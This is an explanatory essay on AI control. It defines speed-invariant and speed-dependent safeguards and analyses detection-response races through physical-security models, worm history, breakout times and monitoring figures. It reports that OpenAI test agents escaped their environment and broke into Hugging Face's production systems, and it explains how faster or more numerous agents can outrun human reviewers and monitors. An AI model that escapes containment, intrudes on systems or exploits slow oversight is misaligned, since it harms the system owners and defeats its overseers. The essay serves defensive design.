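# Speed-invariant and speed-dependent safeguards in AI control

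## What it means for a safeguard to depend on speed

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop someone or something from causing a given harm. Suppose a bank keeps its cash in a locked vault and its deposit boxes in a room with an alarm that calls the police. A burglar has no tool that can cut the vault's door and needs half an hour to force the boxes, while the police need ten minutes to arrive. Both safeguards work. Now suppose the same burglar, with the same tools, does everything a hundred times faster. The burglar forces the boxes in eighteen seconds and is gone before the police arrive. The vault still keeps the burglar out, because the tools cannot cut its door at any speed.

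Computer systems have both kinds of safeguard. An account without permission to delete a database cannot delete it at any speed, and a signature check rejects a forged message however quickly it arrives. An alert about a suspicious action helps only if a person steps in before the harm occurs. Safeguards like the vault are *speed-invariant*, and those like the alarm are *speed-dependent*. These terms, defined below, are not standard in computer security, physical security or AI research. The *adversary* is whoever or whatever is trying to cause the harm, such as a burglar, a computer worm, or an AI agent (an AI system that runs programs, edits files or sends messages instead of only answering questions).

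### AI control, monitors and reviewers

The distinction matters now because of AI agents. An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and *AI control* covers the measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned and works against those measures. Control is therefore separate from making the system well-behaved. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) states that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and that an unaligned one might still be controllable if the safety measures are sufficient. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, distinguishes control from ordinary software monitoring because a highly capable system may try to undermine the mechanisms that constrain it.

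In practice, much of AI control depends on watching what agents do. A *monitor* is a person or program that watches an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the monitor is a second AI system. A *reviewer* is the person who judges what a monitor flags, or what an agent asks permission to do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gathers the leading companies' own figures. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors there flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed only about 50.

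*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four things a reviewer needs to make a difference: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene, and some means of changing the outcome. A faster adversary reduces the time available but leaves the reviewer's authority and means unchanged.

### The definition

Fix a particular harm, a defender, and a period of calendar time such as a night or a year. Let v, the speed factor, be the number of times faster the adversary takes every step while the defender's speed stays the same, so that v = 1 stands for the adversary the safeguard's designers had in mind. Then

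S(v) = the probability that the safeguard prevents the harm over the fixed period when the adversary is v times faster.

Completing the definition requires choosing the highest speed factor worth considering, V, and a tolerance, ε. A safeguard is speed-invariant up to V if S(v) stays within ε of S(1) for every v between 1 and V. It is speed-dependent if S(v) falls more than ε below S(1) for some v in that range.

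In the bank example, suppose the police are equally likely to arrive at any moment between five and fifteen minutes after the alarm, and the burglar needs thirty minutes at ordinary speed. Suppose also that the staff forget to lock the vault one night in fifty, and the burglar then walks in.

| Speed factor v | Time the burglar needs for the boxes | S(v), alarm | S(v), vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
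| 2 | 15 minutes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 7.5 minutes | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 minutes | 0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 18 seconds | 0 | 0.98 |

At ordinary speed the alarm is the better safeguard. It keeps its full value until the burglar is twice as fast, because the original plan had fifteen minutes to spare, and then loses all of it between v = 2 and v = 6. The alarm is therefore speed-invariant up to 2 and speed-dependent up to 6, so a claim that a safeguard is speed-invariant is incomplete unless it names V. The table also shows why a good record against slow adversaries is weak evidence about fast ones. A bank that had only faced burglars at v = 1 would have good reason to prefer the alarm, even though it is worthless by v = 6.

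The fixed period matters because a faster adversary can make more attempts within it. A burglar guessing the vault's combination gets a hundred times as many guesses at v = 100, and whether that is a material change depends on how many combinations there are. The tolerance must also depend on how much harm a failure could cause, because a drop of one percentage point may be acceptable if the worst case is a stolen laptop but unacceptable if it is a catastrophe.

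An alarm that responds to unusually rapid activity fits neither label. It would catch a fast adversary more often than a slow one, so its S(v) would rise with v. This gain is fragile, because an adversary that can act quickly can usually also choose to wait.

### A faster adversary is a slower defender

When a safeguard depends on the defender responding before the adversary finishes its work, only the ratio of their speeds matters. If an agent does in one minute what the designers expected to take a hundred, then during a ten-minute review it can do as much work as they expected it to do in 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. Slowing the reviewer down by a factor of a hundred would have the same effect.

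In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that, according to the timeline that Pistillo and colleagues quote. The *response time*, from the first detectable sign until the defender has stopped the attack, was up to about two hours and 48 minutes, and nearly all of it passed after a person had begun reviewing. An agent a hundred times faster could do as much in that time as this agent could in nearly twelve days.

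The equivalence also helps the defender, because halving the response time has exactly the same effect as halving the adversary's speed, and someone designing a defense usually has more control over the response time.

One limit of the definition is that it speeds up every step, which real adversaries seldom manage. Anthropic reported that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues use this figure to explain why companies feel pressure to remove people from the process. If the model in such a session became a hundred times faster, the waiting would not shrink, so the whole session would run only about 1.25 times faster. Removing the waiting would make the session five times faster with the same model. A company can therefore raise its agents' effective speed factor considerably by asking for fewer approvals, without any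 improvement in the models.

### Four senses of speed

Writers on AI oversight tend to mention speed together with other properties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, says that oversight is difficult where agents "operate at superhuman speed and scale". Phrases like this cover at least four quantities, and an agent can be high on one and low on another.

*Actions per second* is the most literal measure of speed, but it is a poor guide to *time to reach a goal*. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same work tasks, counting only those that both had completed successfully, and found that the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. These figures imply that the agents finished between eight and nine times faster while performing only about a third as many actions per second. A monitor that looked only for a high rate of actions would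 not have flagged them.

The time an agent needs to reach a goal also depends on the task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a finding from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that agents often finish simple, cheap tasks sooner than people but fall behind as tasks get harder. Some tasks that are easy for people are slow or impossible for agents. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, agents that saw only occasional screenshots failed to deal with a moving pop-up window that a person closes easily. More capable models are not necessarily faster. On the *LLM Leaderboard* from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the most capable model, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting, scores 65 on the firm's intelligence index and takes 41.5 minutes per task, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 12 and takes 1.6 minutes.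 An agent's v therefore varies by task, and the relevant value is the one for the harmful task in question.

Increasing the *number of parallel copies* can produce more text than a person could read, even when each copy runs at an ordinary speed. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, it ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They produced 130 billion tokens (the pieces of text, somewhat shorter than a word, in which language models write). Each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second, which is unremarkable, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to read all the output.

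Copies of an agent fill up the reviewers' queue, though they do not shorten a chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before. At about 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take about a hundred weeks to clear, assuming nobody sped up in the emergency. The last flag would wait about two years for a response even if no agent had become faster. The quality of review suffers too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who face a stream of approval requests begin to trust the automated output and approve by reflex, often long before anything visibly goes wrong. Copies can therefore lower the chance that a review prevents harm without changing v.

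The last sense is *speed of searching for flaws*, meaning how soon an adversary finds an unrepaired weakness. A safeguard that looks permanent may last only until the adversary finds one.

### Speed is not capability

The speed factor changes how fast the adversary acts, but not its skills, tools, knowledge or permissions. The burglar at v = 100 still can't get through the vault door without the right cutting equipment, and a burglar who has that equipment can get through at v = 1.

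People often confuse evidence about an AI system's capability with evidence about its speed. The best-known measure of agents' progress, the "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, rates the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long human experts need for them. METR pays experts to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent with a horizon of many hours can complete hard tasks, but the horizon doesn't measure whether it takes minutes or days to do so. When Britain's AI Security Institute let Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. This is evidence of capability in early 2026, but v remains unknown because the institute published no timings.

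Whether a safeguard holds depends on both the adversary's speed and its ability. A speed-invariant safeguard may fail at once against a cleverer adversary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes a dispute over whether safety measures can ever suffice for highly capable systems, and S(v) does not settle it. Speed and ability are also harder to separate over long periods, because a faster adversary completes more work, and some of that work may be learning or searching that gives it new abilities. The definition counts this as an effect of speed, since the slower adversary would not have gained those abilities within the fixed period.

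### Three distinctions that look like this one

Detection can be speed-invariant, so the distinction between speed-invariant and speed-dependent safeguards is not the same as the one between prevention and detection. Airport baggage screening, for example, is a form of detection. Officers look at X-ray images for weapons, and they sometimes miss one, but a bag does not move on until they have cleared it. Running a hundred times faster would not help a passenger get a bag onto the plane before officers have checked it.

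Automating a safeguard does not by itself make it speed-invariant either. A program that cuts an infected computer off from the network two seconds after noticing the infection stops only infections that need more than two seconds to spread. The automated step may also not be the slow one. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by a security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, points out that companies now buy AI systems to sort their security alerts faster, although the repair that follows an alert can take half an hour or far longer. Sorting the alert within milliseconds is then of little use. The essay instead recommends defenses that give a faster intruder no advantage, such as keeping credentials (passwords and their digital equivalents) where the intruder cannot reach them.

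Speed dependence can also be confused with uncertainty. The vault in the table is a probabilistic safeguard, since it fails one night in fifty, but it doesn't depend on speed because its 0.98 chance of holding is the same in every row. A guard who always arrives exactly ten minutes after the alarm is completely predictable, but his usefulness depends on the burglar's speed, and he can't stop one who needs only nine minutes.

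### How fast language models are

For an agent that runs on a language model, v depends first on how quickly the model writes. One version of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists output speeds of 50 to 67 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, depending on how much reasoning the user allows. It lists 54 to 70 for Claude Fable 5.1, 77 to 94 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 89 to 99 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, reaches 1,581.

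A single copy of one of the best models writes around nine to nineteen times as fast as a reviewer can read. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 50 to 99 tokens per second is roughly 2,250 to 4,450 words a minute, while an adult reads about 240. The models don't start answering immediately, however. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra first reasons for 348 seconds, or nearly six minutes.

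Ordinary software can act much faster than a language model. The standard example is SQL Slammer, also known as Sapphire, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without help). It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its course from traffic records. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million probes a second across the internet, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 of them. An infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second on average, and the fastest one observed sent 26,000. A language model that writes 60 tokens a second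 produces about a page of text in the 8.5 seconds of one doubling. Slammer passed its peak in less than the six minutes that GPT-6 Astra may reason before it answers.

The defenders responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites had begun filtering the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognize and block. The filters relieved the congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because nearly every susceptible machine had been infected long before the first filters went up. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the journal version of the study, concluded that the worm's speed had ruled out any human-based response.

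Comparison with an older worm shows that speed defeated the filters. Code Red, in 2001, used the same basic strategy of probing random addresses, but its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. Based on doubling times alone, growth from one machine to 75,000 would take about ten hours for Code Red and a little over two minutes for Slammer. (Slammer's real growth slowed when its own traffic clogged the networks.) A filter installed after one hour would face about three machines infected with Code Red, whereas Slammer would already have finished spreading. Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast, so responding to it in one hour was equivalent to responding to Code Red in nearly eleven days. Code Red was slower partly because it had to wait for a reply from each machine it probed, a delay that a faster processor could not have shortened. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and did not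 need to wait for replies.

One safeguard against the same outbreak was speed-invariant. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, in July 2002, and the worm could not exploit the flaw on a patched machine at 4,000 probes a second or any other rate.

Compared with this record, language models are slow. MalwareTech ranks them among the slowest forms of automation and says WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. This is right about the models and a useful corrective to sales talk about attacks at "machine speed", but it understates how fast agents can act, because they routinely write and run ordinary programs. While a misaligned agent is writing a program, it works perhaps ten or twenty times as fast as its reviewers can read. Once the program is running, its actions happen at the speed of the program and are no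 longer limited by the agent's tokens per second.

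## Detection and response as a race

Decades before AI agents existed, engineers worked out how to calculate whether a defender can respond in time to stop an adversary, first for guarded buildings and then for computer networks. Dividing the adversary's times in these calculations by a speedup factor v shows how much faster the adversary can become before a given response is too late.

### Time-based security

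The simplest version is time-based security, which Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented as a set of formulas for practitioners. Protection time, P, is how long the protective measures hold an attacker up. Detection time, D, is how long the defender takes to notice the attack, and reaction time, R, is how long the defender then takes to halt it. The defender is secure if

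P > D + R.

In a later article, Schwartau applies the formula to a jewelry store. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second, and the robbers assume the police will take two minutes to respond. The store cannot satisfy the inequality, so its owner has to ask how much the robbers can carry off during what Schwartau calls the exposure time, D + R = 121 seconds.

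He recommends assuming P = 0 for computer networks too, because nobody knows how long their protections would hold against a new attack. In his example, a detector notices an intrusion in ten seconds, the notification takes two minutes, the person notified needs five minutes to get to a computer, and the repair takes two more. The exposure time is nine minutes and ten seconds, and a faster adversary gets more done in the same time.

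Assuming P = 0 is a good way to test a response plan, but it leaves out protections that hold no matter how long an attacker has. Schwartau mentions one of these, disconnecting the network entirely, and rejects it because it defeats the purpose of having a network. Most of the protections he has in mind only delay an attacker. Even bank vaults are rated in minutes, by how long a torch of a given temperature needs to cut through the wall. Such a vault is speed-dependent, unlike the one in the earlier bank example, which the burglar's tools could not cut at all.

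Only P in the formula depends on the adversary's speed, so the condition becomes P/v > D + R when the adversary is v times faster.

### Sandia's EASI model

The Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI) accounts for the chance that sensors miss an intruder and the chance that guards arrive late. Bennett (1977) introduced it in *EASI* at Sandia Laboratories as a method simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. EASI calculates the probability of interruption. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes a later version for personal computers, defines this as the probability that the response force arrives before the adversary has completed its task. This probability is the S(v) of a guarded site if the guards can stop the adversary once they arrive. EASI assumes that they can at least delay the adversary until reinforcements come.

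Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, sets out the calculation. The analyst divides the intrusion into a sequence of tasks, gives each task a mean duration and a standard deviation, and places sensors at the start of some of them. The calculation then has three steps:

1. For each sensor, multiply the probability that it detects the intruder by the probability that the alarm reaches the guards. This gives the probability of an alarm.
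2. Compare the time the intruder still needs with the time the guards need. EASI treats both as normally distributed, so their difference has a mean μ (the intruder's mean remaining time minus the guards' mean response time) and a variance σ² (the sum of the two variances). The probability that the guards arrive in time is approximately 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7μ/σ)).
3. Multiply the results of the first two steps by the probability that no earlier sensor raised an alarm, and add up the products for all the sensors.

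In Sasser's example, a saboteur has to get through a fence, across open ground, through a locked door, along a hallway and through a second locked door, which takes 10.6 minutes on average. A camera on the open ground has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, and the sensor on each door has a 97% chance. The guards need four minutes on average to respond, and an alarm reaches them 90% of the time.

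The probability of interruption is only 0.352, because the most reliable sensors are too far along the saboteur's route. Detection at the camera would leave 7.6 minutes, which is plenty of time for the guards, but the camera usually misses the saboteur. The sensor on the outer door is far more reliable, but it leaves only 3.6 minutes, so the guards arrive on average 24 seconds too late. The sensor on the inner door leaves them only six seconds to respond.

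Sasser considers several improvements. A camera with an 80% chance of detection would raise the probability of interruption to 0.751, and guards who arrived in three minutes would raise it to about 0.88. The next table extends the example to faster saboteurs by dividing every task time and its standard deviation by v. The last column assumes that the spread in the guards' response time shrinks in proportion to its mean.

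| Speed factor v | Original site | Better camera | Guards arrive in three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The quicker guards are a better investment than the better camera at v = 1 and v = 2, but the camera is far better at v = 1.5. A site owner who knew only the first row could easily choose the wrong one. Neither is worth buying at v = 3.

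### The critical detection point

The sensor on the outer door in Sasser's example comes just after the *critical detection point*, the last moment at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. The analyst finds this point by working backwards from the end of the intrusion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training course on protecting nuclear material, *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, gives an example in which the guards need 100 seconds to respond. In reverse order, the thief takes 10 seconds to climb the fence, 30 seconds to reach it, 10 seconds to leave through an emergency exit, and 60 seconds to remove the tie-downs that hold the material in place.

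Adding these up from the end gives 10, 40, 50 and 110 seconds. The total passes 100 seconds during the removal of the tie-downs, so the critical detection point comes ten seconds after the thief starts removing them. An alarm on the emergency exit would leave only 50 seconds, so the guards would arrive too late even if the alarm never failed.

Against a faster thief, the critical detection point comes earlier in the intrusion. The guards still need 100 seconds, but a thief working v times as fast does 100 × v seconds of ordinary-speed work in that time. If the thief is 10% faster, the point moves to the start of work on the tie-downs. At v = 2, detection must come while the thief still has 200 seconds of ordinary-speed work left, well before the thief reaches the tie-downs. If v is high enough, the critical detection point lies outside the site, and no sensor inside the site can detect the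 thief in time.

### How much faster the adversary can get

In another exercise from the Oak Ridge course, intruders need 130 seconds to enter a site, take nuclear material and leave, and the guards need 50 seconds to respond. The course lists how much time the intruders still need after each step, and dividing those times by v gives the other columns.

| Step just completed | Time left, v = 1 | Time left, v = 1.5 | Time left, v = 2 | Time left, v = 2.5 |
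|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the site perimeter | 100 s | 67 s | 50 s | 40 s |
| Enter the building | 75 s | 50 s | 38 s | 30 s |
| Break into the storage room | 50 s | 33 s | 25 s | 20 s |
| Gather the material | 35 s | 23 s | 18 s | 14 s |
| Leave the building | 20 s | 13 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| Cross back over the perimeter | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

The guards can win only where the entry is at least 50 seconds. At ordinary speed, an alarm after any of the first three steps is early enough, although the third leaves no margin. At v = 1.5, only the first two are early enough. At v = 2, only the first is, and it leaves no margin. Above v = 2, the guards lose even if every sensor works perfectly and they never misjudge an alarm.

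The general rule is

highest v at which the response still works = time left at first detection ÷ time needed to respond.

Both times are measured at v = 1, and the time needed to respond includes any delay in noticing. For the Oak Ridge site, the threshold is 100 ÷ 50 = 2. This threshold depends on when the first sensor triggers. The Oak Ridge table gives the time left after each step, whereas in EASI the sensors are at the start of a task. A perfect sensor that triggered the moment the intruders touched the perimeter would leave 130 seconds and raise the threshold to 2.6.

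Imperfect sensors weaken the site well before the threshold. The course rates each step by its weakest element (detection, assessment of the alarm, the guards' arrival, or their ability to win) and the site by its best step. The best step here is entry to the building, rated medium. Above v = 1.5, an alarm at that step comes too late, so the site depends on the perimeter, where the guards have only a low chance of recognizing an alarm as genuine.

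The course's most heavily protected example has an even smaller margin. Five armed attackers face guards who need 140 seconds to reach the building. The designers add cameras, a second hardened door and restraints on the containers, which lengthen the attack from 155 to 240 seconds and raise the site's rating from very low to very high. That rating depends on detecting the attackers at the building doors, with 160 seconds of the attack left. The threshold is 160 ÷ 140, or about 1.14, so attackers who were 15% faster would finish before the guards arrived.

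Such thin margins are reasonable against people, because trained attackers differ little in how fast they can run 60 meters or blow open a door, and an analyst can time volunteers doing both. The speed of the next software adversary is much harder to predict. If an adversary works at v = 100 and has 100 seconds of ordinary-speed work left when it is first detected, the defender has to respond within one second. A defender who needs 50 seconds to respond would have to add enough work that the adversary still had 5,000 ordinary-speed seconds left, or about 83 minutes. A delay that a clock enforces, such as a waiting period, does not shrink when the adversary speeds up.

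The Oak Ridge method leaves out time when the adversary is a nonviolent insider, meaning an employee who steals material but will stop when confronted. For this adversary, the course rates only detection and assessment. In its example, requiring two people in the storage room and changing who carries samples out of the building together raise the rating from low to very high. An AI agent resembles an insider because it has legitimate access, but it may carry on after someone notices what it is doing, so the defender still has to stop it in time.

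### Breakout times

The most widely quoted measure of an intruder's speed on computer networks is *breakout time*, from the security company CrowdStrike. It is how long an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to a second machine or to higher privileges. MalwareTech reports CrowdStrike's figures for 2025 as an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds, with data theft following within four minutes.

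CrowdStrike, a security vendor, drew these figures from its own product and published them in a press release about attacks that use AI. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply to MalwareTech, accepts MalwareTech's advice on defense but criticizes its use of the numbers. MalwareTech treats the breakout times as reliable but doubts the same report's claim that attacks by adversaries using AI increased by 89%. Both figures have the same source and selection bias, and outsiders can't inspect the data behind either. The reply also disputes MalwareTech's argument that breakout times were already falling before attackers had generative AI. MalwareTech dates that access from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was in public preview by June 2021, and OpenAI removed the waiting list for its GPT-3 API in November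 2021.

The criticism is a good reason not to use these figures as evidence of a trend or its cause. They are still useful for a rough test of a response plan, because a company that needs a day to contain an intruder will fail whether the true average is 15 minutes or an hour. The average is also a poor target because the fastest intruder was about 64 times as fast as the average one. A company that can respond in ten minutes would stop the average intruder in time but not the fastest.

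After reaching a second machine, an intruder may still have a lot to do before causing serious harm. A company that fails to stop an intruder before breakout may therefore still prevent the theft or the ransom demand, although the intruder becomes harder to contain as they spread.

Assessing alerts faster does little to change the outcome if containment is slow. Suppose analysts take ten minutes to assess an alert and containing the intruder takes another 30. The response takes 40 minutes and the breakout time is 29, so the threshold is 0.73, and even an intruder somewhat slower than average wins. If an AI system assessed the alert instantly, the response would still take 30 minutes, and the threshold would rise only to 0.97. Cutting containment to ten minutes would raise it to 1.45, even if the analysts were as slow as before.

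MalwareTech notes that in many companies, containing a threat after an alert involves several departments and can take days. It estimates that even a language model, at current speeds, would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to process evidence as long as the essay itself. For the clearest alerts, MalwareTech recommends letting software isolate the machine immediately.

The same problem occurs outside computing. *When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a hijacking in February 2014, in which the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva. Detection could hardly have been faster, since the hijacker reported himself. But the plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not then operate before 8:00 on weekdays.

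### Incident records up to 2016

Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real values of protection, detection and reaction time in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 reports of data breaches up to 2016. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malicious software, but only 150 gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days and ranged from ten hours to six years. Fifty-eight gave a usable time to containment, which averaged 10.5 days.

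Only five gave an exact time from the break-in to the theft of data, and four of those also gave an exact time to discovery:

| Year of breach | Time until data theft | Time until discovery | Threshold v, before any time for containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7 days | 10 days | 0.7 |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days | 0.13 |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month | about 0.5 |
| 2015 | 2 months | 1 year | about 0.16 |

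In all four cases, the thieves had the data before the victim knew of the break-in. In the second case, they could have worked at a seventh of their speed and still finished before the victim found out.

Four cases are weak evidence, and Farhang and Grossklags themselves call the timing data insufficient for robust conclusions. The database also overrepresents defenders' failures, because a company that stops an intruder in time usually has no breach to disclose. The containment figures are doubtful too. The database defines containment time as starting at the first compromise, but many companies seem to have counted only the time they spent on recovery. The data also describe the defenses of a decade ago. Still, they show that defenders could lose this race by months to human attackers who were not hurrying.

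Farhang and Grossklags also model a longer contest, in which an attacker repeatedly tries to take over a system and a defender periodically checks it and restores it. If the defender checks often enough to undo each takeover before the next attack begins, the defender controls the system for this share of the time:

1 − (c/2 + d + r) / a,

where a is the time between attacks, c the time between checks, d the detection time and r the reaction time. Protection time does not appear in the formula, so a defender in this position gains more from quicker detection and recovery than from stronger barriers. If the attacker becomes v times faster, a becomes a/v, and the share of time the defender loses grows in proportion to v. With an attack every 100 days, a check every ten, and five days for detection and recovery together, the defender has control 90% of the time. Against an attacker five times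 as fast, that falls to 50%. The model assumes that both sides act on fixed schedules, which real attackers need not do.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The date comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarizes Hugging Face's technical report, and from two *Fortune* articles by Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

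| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents take the first action that investigators later recovered, at 02:28 UTC |
| 11 | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
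| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That is one action every 22 seconds over four and a half days. Forlini reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counted about 700 participating agents, so each agent acted only rarely. A few people working in shifts could have issued commands at the same overall rate. In its technical report, as quoted by Forlini, Hugging Face put more weight on other advantages. Agents can try more routes, replace failed ones sooner, and leave far more evidence for defenders to interpret.

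The agents reached their goals faster than the action count suggests. They went from one compromised machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests Saturday the 11th. Hugging Face either took two days to end the attack or noticed it later and ended it quickly.

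The race has the same outcome in both versions because response time runs from the first detectable sign. About 60 hours passed between the agents' entry and the end of their access. If the harm to prevent was administrator access, the threshold was 13 ÷ 60, or about 0.22, so the agents could have worked at a quarter of their actual speed and still won. Even if response time runs only from the *Journal*'s detection date, the threshold is 13 ÷ 48, or about 0.27.

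OpenAI was slower still, with its alert coming six days after the attack ended and ten days after the first recovered action. Agents working at half the speed would also have finished before the alert. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates that OpenAI could have acted earlier. OpenAI conceded that early signals gave it reason to respond earlier, and that it had not applied its normal safeguards for released models to these internal tests. Jake Williams, another adviser IANS quotes, called the lack of extra monitoring after earlier misuse of an internal system "nothing short of negligence".

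The defenders' slowness therefore determined the outcome of the July incident. Agent speed mattered more in the investigation that followed, when Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the attack within hours. The company estimates that this work would usually take days. The analysis helped it establish which credentials the attacking agents had touched, but could not undo the access they had already gained.

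Agent speed would matter more if the response were better. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which matters because the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI's response to the incident it disclosed in September took at most about two hours and 48 minutes. A response that fast would have a threshold of about 4.6 against agents that need 13 hours. It would have stopped the July agents with hours to spare, but it would fail against agents five times as fast.

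### When engineers count on a human response

Nuclear and chemical engineers also have to decide when a person's response counts as a safeguard, and their rules set a minimum time they must allow for that person to act. In the United States, the nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, sets minimum times, with separate allowances for working out what is wrong and for carrying out the action. If an accident would leave operators less than the minimum, designers must make the protective action automatic. Germany takes a simpler approach, requiring automatic systems to keep a plant safe without operator help for the first 30 minutes of any accident its design must withstand.

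Chemical companies use layer of protection analysis to count the independent safeguards between a fault and an accident. An operator's response to an alarm counts as a safeguard only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that failed, the operator has training and a written procedure, and there is enough time to act. Ten minutes is a common minimum for an action at a control panel, and companies allow longer if someone has to walk to a valve. Even when these conditions hold, analysts commonly assume that the operator will fail one time in ten.

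Suppose a tank overflows 30 minutes after its high-level alarm sounds, and the plant counts an operator as a safeguard only if there are at least ten minutes to respond. The operator counts as long as the tank fills no more than three times as fast as expected. At four times the expected rate, only seven and a half minutes remain, so the operator no longer counts, even though a quick one might still close the valve in time. Under EASI, the operator would get partial credit for that possibility.

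The tank's designers can work this out once, because the size of the pump limits how fast the tank can fill. An AI agent's speed has no comparable fixed limit, so a plan that relies on a human reviewer has to state the highest v it assumes. The plan also needs a realistic response time. The ten-minute minimum is for a trained operator who is already at the panel and knows what action to take. A reviewer may first have to work out what an agent is doing and how to stop it, and OpenAI's response in the September incident took up to 17 times the ten-minute minimum.

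## Access limits: removing the ability to do harm

An access limit denies an agent the permission, credential or connection it would need to take a harmful action. The limit holds even if the defender never notices the attempt, so it does not depend on how quickly the defender can detect and respond.

### Reachability

An analyst can work out in advance what an agent can reach. Suppose a company gives a coding agent its own account, and the company's systems are connected as follows.

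| Having this | gives access to |
|---|---|
| Agent's account | Code repository, test server |
| Code repository | Test key |
| Test key | Test database |
| Maintenance key | Production server |
| Production server | Permission to delete the customer database |
| Backup key | Backup store |

The analyst lists the agent's account, then adds whatever the listed items give access to, repeating this step until a round adds nothing new. The first round adds the code repository and the test server, the second adds the test key, the third adds the test database, and the fourth adds nothing. The agent can therefore reach five items, including its own account, and permission to delete the customer database is not among them.

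This procedure does not depend on the agent's speed. If no sequence of permitted steps ends in the harm, then S(v) = 1 for every v, because a faster agent only gets through the same harmless sequences sooner. Extra attempts do not help either, because every permitted sequence fails, whereas one of a vault's possible combinations opens it. The argument assumes that the table is complete and that the software enforcing the permissions has no flaw the agent can exploit.

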